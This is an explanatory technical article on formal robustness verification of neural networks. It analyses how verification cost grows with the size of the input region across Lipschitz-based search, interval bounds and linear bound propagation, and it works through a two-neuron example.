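# Verifying neural networks at a cost that grows more slowly than the input region

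## What robustness verification proves and how to measure a region

Robustness verification means proving that a neural network gives the same answer for every input in a given region. It grew out of a weakness in image classifiers, networks that assign a picture to one of several classes. A small change to a picture, sometimes too small for a person to see, can change the class the network assigns. Researchers call the changed picture an adversarial example. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, reproduce a case in which changing a single pixel makes a network classify a green traffic light as red. A verifier is a program designed to rule out such cases for every change up to a stated size, including changes nobody has tried.

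The computation needed for a proof depends on both the network and the region. Published bounds on it depend mostly on the network. How it grows with the region has been studied less, but this matters in practice because a method whose computation grew more slowly than the region would make large regions feasible to verify.

### Local robustness and the margin

A classifier takes an input x, a list of n numbers (for a greyscale image, one brightness value per pixel), and computes a score for each class. Its answer is the class with the highest score. The input region is the set of inputs over which that answer must stay the same. It usually contains every input within a distance r, called the radius, of one reference input. The region is a box with sides of length 2r if distance means the largest change in any single coordinate (the L∞ norm), and a ball if distance is Euclidean. A network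 is locally robust on the region if it gives the same answer at every point in it.

The margin reduces this condition to a single number. For a network with scores f₁, f₂ and so on, and correct class c, the margin at x is the score of the correct class minus the best other score:

w(x) = f_c(x) − max f_i(x), taken over all i ≠ c

The network's answer is right when w(x) is positive, so the network is right on the whole region exactly when the minimum of w over the region is positive. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) builds the subtraction into the network by adding a linear layer that outputs the correct answer's score minus each of the other scores. Verification means minimising w over the region, which is hard because w can have many local minima and a search that only moves downhill may stop at one that isn't the lowest.

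A positive lower bound on the minimum is enough to prove robustness, so a verifier does not need the exact value. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a verifier as a function that returns 1 when it has proved robustness, −1 when it has found an input in the region that gets a different answer, and 0 when it has done neither.

### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is sound if it never declares an unsafe region safe. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a verdict of safe or unsafe. A proof requires soundness, but designers often give up completeness for speed. Many fast verifiers replace the non-linear parts of the network with simpler linear or quadratic bounds and use these to compute a lower bound on the margin. If that lower bound is negative, the network may be unsafe, or the bound may just be loose. *E-Globe* (2026) notes that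 this leaves many cases "unknown", and that settling them typically takes a further search that can involve exponentially many subproblems.

A complete verifier is guaranteed to reach an answer only if it has unlimited time. In practice, users set a time limit, so complete verifiers can also return "unknown". The experiments in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gave each query 45 seconds of search. About 1% of queries ran out of time on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), 1.6% on traffic signs, and 5% on TaxiNet, a network for steering an aircraft along a taxiway.

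Rounding can also make a verifier unsound. The definitions above treat the network as an exact function of real numbers, but most constraint solvers compute with rounded numbers. Huang and colleagues relay a report that Reluplex, an early complete verifier, produced several false positives, possibly because of its floating-point arithmetic.

### Linear pieces and Lipschitz constants

Almost every method in this field exploits one of two facts about networks. The first concerns the activation function, the non-linear step that each neuron applies to its weighted sum of inputs. The most common choice is ReLU, defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z). For any given input, each ReLU neuron is either on, passing its value through unchanged, or off, outputting zero. Once the on/off state of every neuron is fixed, only weighted sums remain, so the whole network is a single linear function. *Hierarchical verification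 for adversarial robustness* explains that each on/off pattern belongs to one flat-sided part of the input space. These parts are the network's linear pieces, and inside each one the boundary between two classes is also flat.

A neuron is unstable on a region if the computed bounds allow its input to be both positive and negative there. A region with no unstable neurons lies inside one linear piece of the network and is easy to check. For methods of this kind, unstable neurons make a region difficult to verify.

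The other useful fact is that a network's output cannot change arbitrarily fast. A number K is a Lipschitz constant of the margin if

|w(x) − w(y)| ≤ K · ‖x − y‖ for all x and y in the region

Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018), in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, show that such a constant exists for the common layer types, including sigmoid, hyperbolic tangent and softmax layers, and that a layer's weights give an upper bound for it. With the constant K, evaluating the network once at the reference input is enough to prove that a region around it is safe. If the margin at the reference input is m, then at distance d it is at least m − K·d, so it stays positive at every distance below m/K. This distance is called a certified radius because the answer is proved not to change within it, though the network may well be safe much further out.

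A black-box method only evaluates the network at chosen points, perhaps with K supplied from outside, while a white-box method also uses the weights. The distinction matters more as networks grow. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (2023) describes layer-by-layer analysis as computationally impractical for large language models and black-box approaches as likely to be more feasible.

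### Why test points cannot replace a proof

Testing many points takes much less computation than verification, but it can only refute robustness, which takes a single failure. It cannot prove robustness, because a region of real-valued inputs contains infinitely many points and only finitely many can be tested. Attack algorithms, which search for failures by following the slope of the network, have the same limitation. Ruan and colleagues point out that when such an algorithm finds no adversarial example, there are still no grounds to conclude that none exists.

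Three ReLU neurons are enough to build a bad case. Choose a point c and a small width δ, and let the margin be

s(x) = 1 − (2/δ) · [ReLU(x − c + δ) − 2·ReLU(x − c) + ReLU(x − c − δ)]

The bracket is a triangular bump of height δ centred on c, and is zero further than δ from c. The margin is therefore 1 outside the bump, falls to −1 at c, and is negative on a stretch of length δ. If δ is one billionth, a million random test points on an interval of length 1 containing this stretch would all miss it with a probability of about 99.9%.

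A spike this hard to detect has to be very steep, and this one has a slope of 2/δ, or two billion. If K is known and small, no such spike can exist, and a finite set of evaluations can be a proof, provided the points are close enough together. The required spacing and number of points depend on K, the margin and the size of the region.

### Cost in neurons and cost in input dimensions

The survey by Huang and colleagues describes two ways to state how much computation verification needs. One counts hidden neurons, and the survey traces it to the 2017 paper in which Katz and colleagues presented Reluplex. Reluplex translates the network into a set of constraints in which every hidden neuron contributes two variables, its value before and after the activation function, so the number of hidden neurons is a natural measure of the problem's size. A related encoding gives each ReLU neuron a variable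 that is 0 when the neuron is off and 1 when it is on. N neurons then allow up to 2^N combinations, which makes it easier to see why verification is hard. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) also ties the worst-case complexity to the number of non-linearities.

Researchers have mostly measured progress in the same unit, the number of neurons. The first solver-based verifiers handled fewer than 100 neurons, according to *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024). *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* reports that verification is now difficult for networks of more than a few million neurons.

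The alternative is to count input dimensions, as Ruan and colleagues do. Their tool, DeepGO, evaluates the network at a series of inputs and uses a Lipschitz constant to bound the output between them. The number of variables it searches over depends on how many input dimensions may change, and hidden neurons don't add to it, though they make each evaluation slower.

The problem is NP-complete by either measure, but whether verification is tractable for a given class of networks can still depend on which measure is used. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (2020) studies networks with one hidden layer and two-level lattice networks, which combine linear functions through minima and maxima. For both, the computation needed for verification grows polynomially with the number of neurons when everything else stays fixed, but exponentially with the input dimension.

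Neither unit measures how far the region extends. If the box around a picture widens from radius r to 2r, the network still has N neurons and n inputs, so a bound written in N and n stays the same. The actual work can change a great deal. More neurons may become unstable in the wider box, which leaves a white-box method with more cases to split, and a black-box method has a larger region to cover with its evaluations.

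Experiments can also hide the effect. Ruan and colleagues compared DeepGO with Reluplex on six networks of 100 to 1,000 neurons. Reluplex took almost two minutes at 100 neurons and 14 minutes at 200, and timed out on the other four networks, while DeepGO took between 0.4 and 15.1 seconds on each of the six. (The Reluplex times came from an earlier paper, which had used a more powerful machine.) The comparison is good evidence of how running time changes with the number of neurons, but it doesn't show the effect of region size because every run covered the same input region, a square with sides of length 10.

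Larger regions are useful because a proof about a small one may cover only a single example. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* observes that the neighbourhood around a reference picture can be so small that it contains no other picture from the test data. To find larger regions, *LEVIS* (2024) searches for the largest one that a verifier can still certify, rather than verifying a region chosen in advance.

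### Four sizes for one region

The "size" of a region can mean at least four things: its radius (or side length), its volume, the number of discrete points in it, or the number of the network's linear pieces it crosses. The first three grow at roughly similar rates in two or three dimensions, but at very different rates in the much higher-dimensional input space of an image classifier.

A grey picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 pixels, each with a brightness stored in 8 bits as a whole number from 0 to 255. If each pixel can change by at most one grey level, it has three possible values, and the region contains 3^784 pictures, or about 10^374. If each pixel can change by up to two levels, the region contains 5^784 pictures, or about 10^548. Both counts ignore clipping, which leaves fewer options for pixels that are already fully black or white. Because the number of pictures is finite, testing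 all of them would be a valid proof, but no computer will ever be able to finish the test.

The larger of these two regions has twice the radius of the smaller, about 10^174 times as many points, and 2^784 (about 10^236) times the volume. The number of points grows by less than the volume because the grid is coarse at this scale. Doubling the radius from k grey levels to 2k multiplies the options per pixel by (4k + 1)/(2k + 1), which is 5/3 for k = 1 and comes close to 2 only when k is large.

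The number of linear pieces follows no such formula, because it depends on where the network bends. If both boxes lie inside one piece, doubling the radius adds no pieces. If the larger box includes an area where many neurons switch, the number can jump. The amount of computation some methods need already depends on this number. *DISCO Verification* (Girard-Satabin, Varasse and colleagues, 2021) divides verification into one linear subproblem per piece and estimates empirically how many pieces a network has. The running time of the algorithm in *Safety verification of Neural-Network-based controllers* (2023) depends on how many linear regions it identifies and how many corners they have.

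Verification is sublinear if the computation it needs grows more slowly than in proportion to the region's size, so the term has a definite meaning only once the measure of size is named. Suppose a method's computation grows as r^2, where r is the region's radius. This is worse than linear in the radius. But the volume of a 784-dimensional box grows as r^784, so the same computation grows as the volume to the power 2/784, which is far below linear. Even computation that grows as r^783, which is hopeless in practice, is sublinear in volume. In high dimensions, sublinearity in volume is therefore much easier to achieve than sublinearity in radius.

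### A network with two neurons

One very small network makes it possible to compare costs by hand. It has a single input x and two ReLU neurons, and its margin on the interval from −r to r is

w(x) = 1.5 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)

It could come from a classifier whose correct class scores 1.5 + ReLU(x − 1) and whose only other class scores ReLU(x). Below x = 0 both neurons are off and the margin is 1.5. Between 0 and 1 one neuron is on and the margin is 1.5 − x. Above 1 both are on, their slopes cancel, and the margin stays at 0.5. The minimum is 1.5 − r for r below 1 and 0.5 for every larger r, including r = 1, so it is always positive and the network is safe on every interval.

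| Radius r | Length 2r | Points at spacing 0.01 | Linear pieces | Minimum of w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 101 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 201 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 20 | 2,001 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 200,001 | 3 | 0.5 |

With one input, volume is just length, so radius, volume and the number of points grow together, but the number of pieces stops at three. The steepest slope is 1, so the best Lipschitz constant is K = 1, and one evaluation at the centre gives a certified radius of 1.5/1 = 1.5, while the true safe radius is infinite. This gap makes the example useful because nothing changes beyond x = 1, and methods differ in how much computation they need to establish that.

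### What a sublinear bound has to cover

For any fixed ReLU network, verification is already sublinear in the region's radius, volume and number of points. The two-neuron network has four possible on/off patterns, of which three occur, and a network with N neurons has at most 2^N. A verifier could solve one linear problem for each pattern, and its running time would have an upper limit that depends on the region only through the number of digits in r. The number of linear pieces cannot keep growing with the region either, because it is finite over the whole input space.

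This is true and of no use. At 300 neurons the ceiling is about 2 × 10^90 patterns. The trick works only because the bound may depend on the network in any way whatever. Write T(f, R) for the cost of verifying network f on region R. The trivial statement is that for each f there is some constant C_f with T(f, R) ≤ C_f for every R. A statement with content would bound a whole class of networks at once, for example

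T(f, R) ≤ p(N, n) · g(size of R) for every network f in the class

where p is a polynomial in the numbers of neurons and inputs, and g grows more slowly than its argument. The class might be all ReLU networks whose Lipschitz constant stays below some K and whose margin stays above some positive number. The larger the class, the stronger the claim.

This goal does not seem to have a standard published statement. In the list of future challenges that ends the survey by Huang and colleagues, the entry on scalable verification concerns tight bounds for state-of-the-art networks and does not mention larger regions. Huang's lecture slides, *Algorithmic Perspectives on the Certification of Machine Learning*, list "Scalability" as one of three challenges for verification but set no target for it. The abstract of *Bridging formal methods and machine learning with model checking and global optimisation*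 (Bensalem, Huang and colleagues, 2024) recommends global optimisation because it provably converges to the optimum, but does not address how the required computation should grow.

Ruan and colleagues argue that their search over a single input dimension converges in "linear time with respect to the size of region". This leaves open whether any method can achieve sublinear growth, and for which networks. They did not need to specify whether "size" meant radius or volume, because the two are proportional in one dimension. In 784 dimensions they are not, so whether growth is sublinear depends on which measure is used.

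## Searching the region with a Lipschitz constant

DeepGO, the tool by Ruan and colleagues, uses a Lipschitz constant K to choose where to evaluate the network and when to stop. It is based on an algorithm that Piyavskii and Shubert introduced in 1972 for optimising functions in general. In the worst case, the number of evaluations depends on K, the region and the accuracy required.

### The sawtooth bound

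Take a network with a single input x, and suppose the search has evaluated the margin w at a point y. Because the margin changes by at most K per unit of distance,

w(x) ≥ w(y) − K|x − y|

The right-hand side has the shape of a tent with its peak at y. Each evaluated point adds another tent, and the highest tent at any x is still a valid lower bound on the margin there. Together the tents form a sawtooth line that touches w at the evaluated points and dips between them. Between two neighbouring points p < q, the lowest part of the dip, its tip, is at

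x = (p + q)/2 − (w(q) − w(p))/(2K)

and its height is

z = (w(p) + w(q))/2 − K(q − p)/2

The lowest tip on the whole interval is a lower bound l on the minimum of w, and the lowest margin evaluated so far is an upper bound u. DeepGO next evaluates the margin at the lowest tip, which replaces one deep dip with two shallower ones. It stops when u − l is at most a chosen tolerance t. A verifier that only has to determine the sign of the margin can stop earlier, as soon as l is positive, which means the region is safe, or u is negative, which means the search has found a failure.

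On the two-neuron example with r = 2 and K = 1, five evaluations are enough:

| Evaluations so far | New point | Margin there | Lowest tip l | Lowest value u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 and 2 | 1.5 and 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The fourth evaluation leaves l unchanged because another dip is equally deep. After the fifth, every tip is above zero, so the network is safe on the whole interval.

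### The cost in one dimension

The number of evaluations grows at most linearly with the interval's side length s, because the search cannot place its points too close together. While the search is running, u − l is greater than t. Each new point lies under a tip of height l, and its neighbours have margins of at least u. The sawtooth falls from neighbour to tip with slope K, so the distance between them is more than t/K. The interval therefore has room for fewer than Ks/t + 1 points.

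Ruan and colleagues reach the same conclusion in a different way, as a step in their proof that the problem is NP-complete. They show that each evaluation raises the dip it splits by more than t/2. This alone does not limit the number of steps, since many other dips may be just as deep, but the spacing argument supplies the missing limit.

A constant margin is the hardest case. Every tip between two points at distance d lies Kd/2 below the true value, so the search can stop only when every gap is at most 2t/K wide. That takes about Ks/(2t) evaluations. With K = 10, s = 1 and t = 0.05, the gaps must be at most 0.01 wide, which takes about 100 evaluations if the points are evenly spaced. DeepGO halves its gaps on a constant function, so the first width it reaches below 0.01 is 1/128, and it would use 129 evaluations.

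### Why a black-box method cannot do better

Suppose the margin equals m everywhere on an interval of length s, and a method is given K but can otherwise only evaluate the network. Every evaluation returns m and rules out a drop of more than t only within a distance t/K, a stretch of length 2t/K. Fewer than Ks/(2t) of these stretches cannot cover the interval, so some point p lies outside all of them. Another margin function could equal m at every evaluated point and still fall by more than t at p without exceeding the slope K. The method cannot distinguish the two functions, so it cannot guarantee accuracy t.

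It makes no difference how the method chooses its points, even if it uses earlier results to choose later ones. If only the sign of the margin matters, the same argument with m in place of t gives a minimum of about Ks/(2m) evaluations.

Proving that a value is the minimum can take far more evaluations than finding it. *Regret analysis of the Piyavskii-Shubert algorithm for global Lipschitz optimization* (2020) shows that, for favourable functions, the number of evaluations the sawtooth search needs to reach a nearly optimal point grows only logarithmically as the tolerance shrinks. On a constant function, one evaluation anywhere finds the minimum. Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*, point out that certifying that minimum still takes on the order of (K/t)^n evaluations in n dimensions, where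 K is the Lipschitz constant and t is the tolerance, because a small dip could lie between the evaluated points.

Their main result gives the cost for each individual function. Written for a minimum, the number of evaluations is roughly proportional to

∫ dx / (w(x) − min w + t)^n

taken over the region. Up to a logarithmic factor, no certified method can beat this, even one designed with full knowledge of the function, as long as the K it must allow for is larger than the function's true constant. When the two are equal there are exceptions in two or more dimensions. For a function shaped like a cone with slope exactly K, two evaluations are enough.

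The integral also shows when the search can be sublinear. Searching takes much more computation where the margin is close to its minimum than where it is much higher. If the margin rises steadily with distance from a single lowest point, the integral grows only with the logarithm of the radius. In one dimension with slope 1 and t = 0.05, it is 10.6 at r = 10 and 15.2 at r = 100. But verification matters most where the margin falls towards a class boundary, so the margin won't necessarily have this shape.

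### Covering the two-neuron network

The two-neuron example has a long flat stretch, and searching it takes more evaluations as the region grows. With a Lipschitz constant of K = 1, an evaluation at y covers every point less than w(y) from y. Since w(0) = 1.5, the evaluation at 0 covers every point between −1.5 and 1.5.

At r = 10 this leaves 8.5 units on each side. The margin on the left is 1.5, so one evaluation covers 3 units and three are enough. On the right the margin is 0.5 and one evaluation covers only 1 unit, so the method needs nine. The total is 13. At r = 100 there are 98.5 units left on each side, which take 33 and 99 evaluations, and the total is 133. (Finding the minimum to within 0.05, rather than just its sign, would take about 95 evaluations at r = 10, because the flat stretch on the right then needs a point every 0.1 units.)

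So a radius ten times as large needs about ten times as many evaluations, although the number of linear pieces stays at three.

### Several dimensions

With n inputs, and distance measured as the largest change in any coordinate, an evaluation covers a box with sides of 2t/K. A full grid over a box with side length s needs about

(Ks/(2t))^n

evaluations. With the values used above (K = 10, s = 1, t = 0.05) and eight inputs, that is 100^8, or 10^16. At a million evaluations per second, the grid would take about 300 years. Doubling s multiplies the number by 2^8 = 256.

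The volume of the box is s^n, so the amount of computation is exactly proportional to the volume and is a polynomial of degree n in the side length. The argument from the constant margin carries over to n dimensions, with small boxes in place of short stretches, so a black-box method cannot improve on either growth rate in the worst case. Ruan and colleagues' claim of "linear time" for a single input therefore extends to several inputs only if "size" means volume.

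DeepGO does not use a grid. It nests one-dimensional searches inside each other:

min w(x₁, …, x_n) = min over x₁ of ( min over x₂ of ( … min over x_n of w ) )

With two inputs, an outer search runs over x₁. For each x₁ it tries, an inner search holds x₁ fixed and minimises over x₂. This avoids a difficulty with the sawtooth in several dimensions, where the tents become cones and the lowest point between them is hard to find. Bachoc and colleagues say the time for that step grows steeply with the dimension. Their alternative is to divide the region into a tree of cells and always split the most promising one.

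Nesting does not change the worst case. If each level needs 100 evaluations, n levels need 100^n. Errors also add up from level to level, so each level needs a stricter tolerance than the final answer. Ruan and colleagues describe an adaptive variant that keeps all the inner searches open and continues whichever looks most promising. It can save a great deal of work on an uneven function, but not on a flat one.

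### What the experiments measured

The previous section's comparison on six small networks with two inputs also included SHERLOCK, a tool that combines local search with mixed-integer optimisation. On the network with 1,000 neurons, DeepGO took 1.8 seconds and SHERLOCK took 7 minutes 57.8 seconds, while Reluplex timed out. DeepGO's slowest case, at 15.1 seconds, was a network with only 250 neurons arranged in six layers. This is consistent with the analysis, which predicts that the number of evaluations depends much more on the shape of the function than on the number of neurons.

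The exact ratios are less reliable because the tools did not run on identical networks. Ruan and colleagues took the other tools' times from the SHERLOCK paper but trained their own six networks on that paper's data.

For image classification, they trained seven convolutional networks with 5 to 19 layers on MNIST digits reduced to 14 by 14 pixels. They chose 20 images and four groups of eight pixels, and let the pixels in one group take any value from 0 to 1 while the other 188 stayed fixed. One network classified a picture as a zero with 99.95% confidence. DeepGO found that no change to the eight pixels could lower this below 74.36%, so none could change the classification. For another network and a picture of a nine, changes to eight pixels could lower the confidence to 1.8%.

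These are large changes to a small part of a picture. Robustness usually refers to small changes to every pixel, which would require a search over all 196 dimensions. Even in eight dimensions, the tests must have needed far fewer evaluations than a grid with K = 10. The true slopes may have been small, the adaptive search may have skipped most of the box, or DeepGO may have used a value of K that was too low.

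Neither the MNIST tests nor the comparison with SHERLOCK varies the side length of the region, so only the mathematics supports the linear growth in s.

### Estimating K from sampled slopes

An estimate of K that is ten times too high multiplies the worst-case number of evaluations by ten in one dimension and by 10^8 in eight. Ruan and colleagues therefore propose updating K during the search. They take the steepest slope between neighbouring evaluated points and multiply it by a factor η greater than 1. They argue that, as the number of points goes to infinity, this estimate approaches η times the steepest true slope, and so ends up above the smallest valid constant.

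The argument does not cover searches that stop after finitely many steps, as all real searches do. The narrow spike from the previous section is a counterexample. If the first two evaluations miss it, both return a margin of 1, so the sampled slope is zero, which makes the estimate of K zero. The sawtooth becomes a flat line at 1, so u equals l and the search stops with a false proof.

Running the search for longer may not help either. Suppose the lowest margin found so far is 0.5, in a gentle valley, and the estimate of K is 2. Elsewhere, two neighbouring points 0.4 apart both have a margin of 1. The tip between them is at 1 − 2 × 0.4/2 = 0.6. Because this is above 0.5, the search never returns to that gap, and a narrow spike inside it would never appear in the sampled slopes. The limit argument assumes that the points eventually fill the whole interval, but the search saves work by leaving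 such gaps unsampled.

With sampled slopes, the method is a good heuristic for finding low margins but not a sound verifier. Bachoc and colleagues interpret their lower bound as a sign that no certified method can adapt to an unknown K, which suggests that a better estimation rule would not make the method sound.

A sound K has to be computed from the weights. Multiplying bounds for the individual layers is simple but can give a value that is far too high. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (2025) describes LipSDP, which computes a certified upper bound by convex optimisation. *ExLipBaB* (2026) computes the exact constant of a piecewise linear network by repeatedly splitting the problem, and still gives a valid upper bound if it stops early. With either method, computing K adds to the total computation needed for verification. A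 network can also be trained to have a small K, which suits a different kind of certificate.

A search can also do without K if the inputs are restricted. Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016), in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, search a region in discrete steps. Their guarantee requires the steps to be "minimal", meaning that no finer step could reveal a change of class that the endpoints do not show. For images with whole-number brightness values, a change of one grey level meets this condition, because no image exists in between. But an exhaustive search in such steps has to visit every image in the region, and they call it impractical.

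### Later work on Lipschitz search

In *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2023) present DeepAgn, DeepGO's direct successor, which is designed to work on any network with a Lipschitz constant. They prove that recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, also have one if their inputs are bounded. DeepAgn keeps DeepGO's sawtooth, nested searches and estimate of K from sampled slopes, and needs only the network's confidence values.

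Its running time depends little on architecture. For recurrent networks with 64 hidden neurons, an input of 4 frames took 254 seconds on average and one of 56 frames took 314 seconds. But the time grows exponentially with the number of pixels that may change.

The same paper tests what happens when K is too small. With K fixed at 0.1, DeepAgn reported the wrong safe radius. It found the correct radius with K at 1 or above, and larger values only made it slower. In another test, on a speech classifier, Zhang and colleagues changed selected points of a recording by up to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and reported that the network was safe for the first two sizes. They then gave 0.1591 as the exact maximum safe radius. If 0.2 and 0.1591 measure the same distance, one of these results must be wrong. This experiment varies the size of the region, but the paper gives no running times for the different sizes.

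More recent research applies the search to problems with very few dimensions. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) studies how a picture of a flat object changes when the camera moves. The researchers use a Lipschitz search to bound each pixel's value over a range of camera positions, then pass these bounds to a separate verifier for the network. If only one angle varies, the search is one-dimensional however many pixels the picture has. They also derive K from the camera's geometry instead of estimating it from samples, which avoids the problem with DeepGO's estimate.

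When the range of rotation in their experiments grew from 5 to 20 degrees, the average number of search steps rose from 17.5 to 72.5 on MNIST and from 35.5 to 90.5 on CIFAR-10, factors of 4.1 and 2.5. Running time rose by factors of 5.2 and 5.4. For a range four times as wide, this is roughly the linear growth that the theory predicts, but it is weak evidence because there are only two ranges and the bounds were looser for the wider one. The times also cover only the pixel bounds, not the verification of the network, which succeeded less often as the region grew. Under sideways turns of the camera, the share of MNIST images with a proof fell from 76% at 1 degree to 25% at 5 degrees and zero at 10.

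Other work combines Lipschitz bounds with splitting the region into smaller parts. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) mentions a 2023 verifier that achieves completeness for smooth networks this way.

### What quantum search would change

The black-box lower bound applies to ordinary computers. A quantum computer running Grover's search algorithm can find one failure among M candidate points with about √M evaluations. No quantum algorithm that only evaluates the candidates can do better by more than a constant factor.

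Quantum search over the grid would reduce the worst case from (Ks/(2t))^n evaluations to about (Ks/(2t))^(n/2). In the eight-dimensional example, 10^16 evaluations become 10^8, and doubling s multiplies the number by 16 instead of 256. The number of evaluations would grow sublinearly with the region's volume and the number of grid points, but with more than two inputs it would still grow faster than linearly with the radius. Checking all 10^374 pictures within one grey level of a 784-pixel picture would still take about 10^187 evaluations. The search also has a small probability of missing a failure. Repeating it makes this probability as small as desired but never zero, so the result is not strictly a proof.

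The published quantum verifier, described in *Quantum Robustness Verification* (Franco, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2022), instead starts from the encoding that gives each unstable neuron a variable equal to 0 or 1. A quantum device proposes values for these variables, then an ordinary computer solves the remaining linear problem and sends back a new constraint. The two repeat this until their answers agree. The quantum device searches over on/off patterns rather than points in the region, so the region's size affects the amount of computation through the number of unstable neurons. The method uses quantum annealing or an approximate optimisation algorithm, so it does not get the square-root speed-up of Grover's algorithm. Franco and colleagues present it as a proof of concept that could not compete with classical solvers on the hardware of the time.

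## Certificates from a single pass through the network

A search that uses a Lipschitz constant needs more evaluations as the region grows, but two other approaches take the same time whatever the radius. Bound propagation passes the whole input region through the network layer by layer and computes a range that contains every possible output. The other approach is to build the network with a small, known Lipschitz constant, so that the margin at a single input gives a certified radius. Both approaches are sound but incomplete, and they fail to produce a proof when the radius is too large.

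### Interval bounds

The simplest kind of bound propagation keeps two numbers for each neuron, a lower limit and an upper limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give the rule for a linear layer y = Wx + b whose inputs lie between l and u:

lower limit of y = W⁺l + W⁻u + b

upper limit of y = W⁺u + W⁻l + b

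Here W⁺ contains the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. An input contributes least at its lower limit if its weight is positive and at its upper limit if its weight is negative. ReLU never decreases, so it turns the range from l to u into one from max(0, l) to max(0, u). The radius r is used only to set the limits on the first layer's inputs, so the calculation takes a small multiple of the time for an ordinary evaluation, whether r is 0.01 or 1,000.

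The region is safe if the lower limit of the correct class's score is above the upper limit of every other score. *TorchLean* (2026), which formalises neural networks in the Lean proof assistant, points out that this test replaces a check of infinitely many inputs with a finite set of inequalities.

In the two-neuron example, ReLU(x) is at most r and ReLU(x − 1) is at least 0, so

w(x) ≥ 1.5 − r

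This is the exact minimum for r up to 1. Beyond that, the bound keeps falling while the true minimum stays at 0.5. From r = 1.5 the bound is no longer positive and the proof fails. The bound combines the worst case for the first neuron with the worst case for the second, but no single input produces both when r exceeds 1, because the first occurs at x = r and the second only when x is at most 1.

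This kind of error accumulates with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give an example with two inputs between −1 and 1 and a layer that computes their sum and their difference. Adding the two results gives 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. Interval bounds allow the sum and the difference to vary independently between −2 and 2, so they give a range of −4 to 4 for the total. If a network repeats this layer, the ratio of the computed range's width to the true width doubles every two layers, reaching 1,024 after 20 layers.

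### Linear bounds

CROWN, which Huan Zhang and colleagues presented in 2018, and DeepPoly, which Gagandeep Singh and colleagues presented in 2019, reduce this error by keeping track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. They replace every unstable neuron with a pair of straight lines. If the neuron's input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, then

λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU graph. The lower line can have any slope λ from 0 to 1. Stable neurons are already linear, so they need no approximation.

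Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, describe how the method combines these lines. It starts from the margin and works backwards, replacing the outputs of each layer with linear expressions in that layer's inputs. Where a neuron has a positive coefficient the method uses its lower line, and where the coefficient is negative it uses the upper line. At the end only the network's inputs remain, in an expression A·x + c that is never above the margin. Over a box of radius r around x₀, its minimum is

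A·x₀ + c − r‖A‖₁

where ‖A‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. The method needs l and u for every neuron before it can draw the lines, and it finds them by running the same procedure on the earlier layers. The number of passes therefore depends on the depth of the network but not on the radius.

For r above 1, both neurons in the two-neuron example are unstable. The upper line for ReLU(x) is (x + r)/2 and the lower line for ReLU(x − 1) is λ(x − 1), so

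w(x) ≥ 1.5 − (x + r)/2 + λ(x − 1)

A common rule sets λ to 0 when the neuron's range extends further below zero than above it, as it does here. The minimum is then 1.5 − r, no better than the interval bound. With λ = 1/2, the terms in x cancel and the bound improves to 1 − r/2. The α-CROWN refinement finds such slopes by gradient ascent. With a fixed number of steps, its running time still does not depend on the radius.

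| Radius r | True minimum of w | Interval bound | Linear bound with the best slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.5 | −8.5 | −4 |

The better bound extends the proof from r < 1.5 to r < 2, and then it fails too. To see why, take a neuron whose input equals c at the centre of the region and varies by up to ar in either direction. While ar is below |c| the neuron is stable and causes no error. Above that, the upper line is too high at z = 0 by

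(a²r² − c²)/(2ar)

which approaches ar/2 as r increases. Each unstable neuron therefore adds an error that eventually grows in proportion to the radius, and a wider region also makes more neurons unstable. A larger radius costs no extra time, but the bound becomes steadily looser until it is useless.

An experiment by Vorobyov and Ilyushin shows how quickly errors in early layers spread. They ran CROWN on MNIST networks with 256 neurons per layer, at an L∞ radius of 0.02, but used interval bounds for some of the intermediate limits. For the smallest network, 256×2, the result matched ordinary CROWN to within rounding. The bounds differed by up to 5.6 for 256×4 and by up to 792 for 256×6, the latter far larger than any plausible margin.

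### Training a network so that its bounds are tight

The failure at r = 1.5 comes from the way the example network computes its margin, since the margin itself is easy to bound. The same function can be written with one neuron placed after the other:

w(x) = 0.5 + ReLU(1 − ReLU(x))

This equals the original margin at every x. The interval rule now puts ReLU(x) between 0 and r, and 1 − ReLU(x) between 1 − r and 1. The last ReLU cannot go below zero, so the lower bound is 0.5 + max(0, 1 − r), which is the true minimum at every radius. Two networks can therefore compute the same function while a one-pass method proves one of them safe on every interval and the other only up to radius 1.5.

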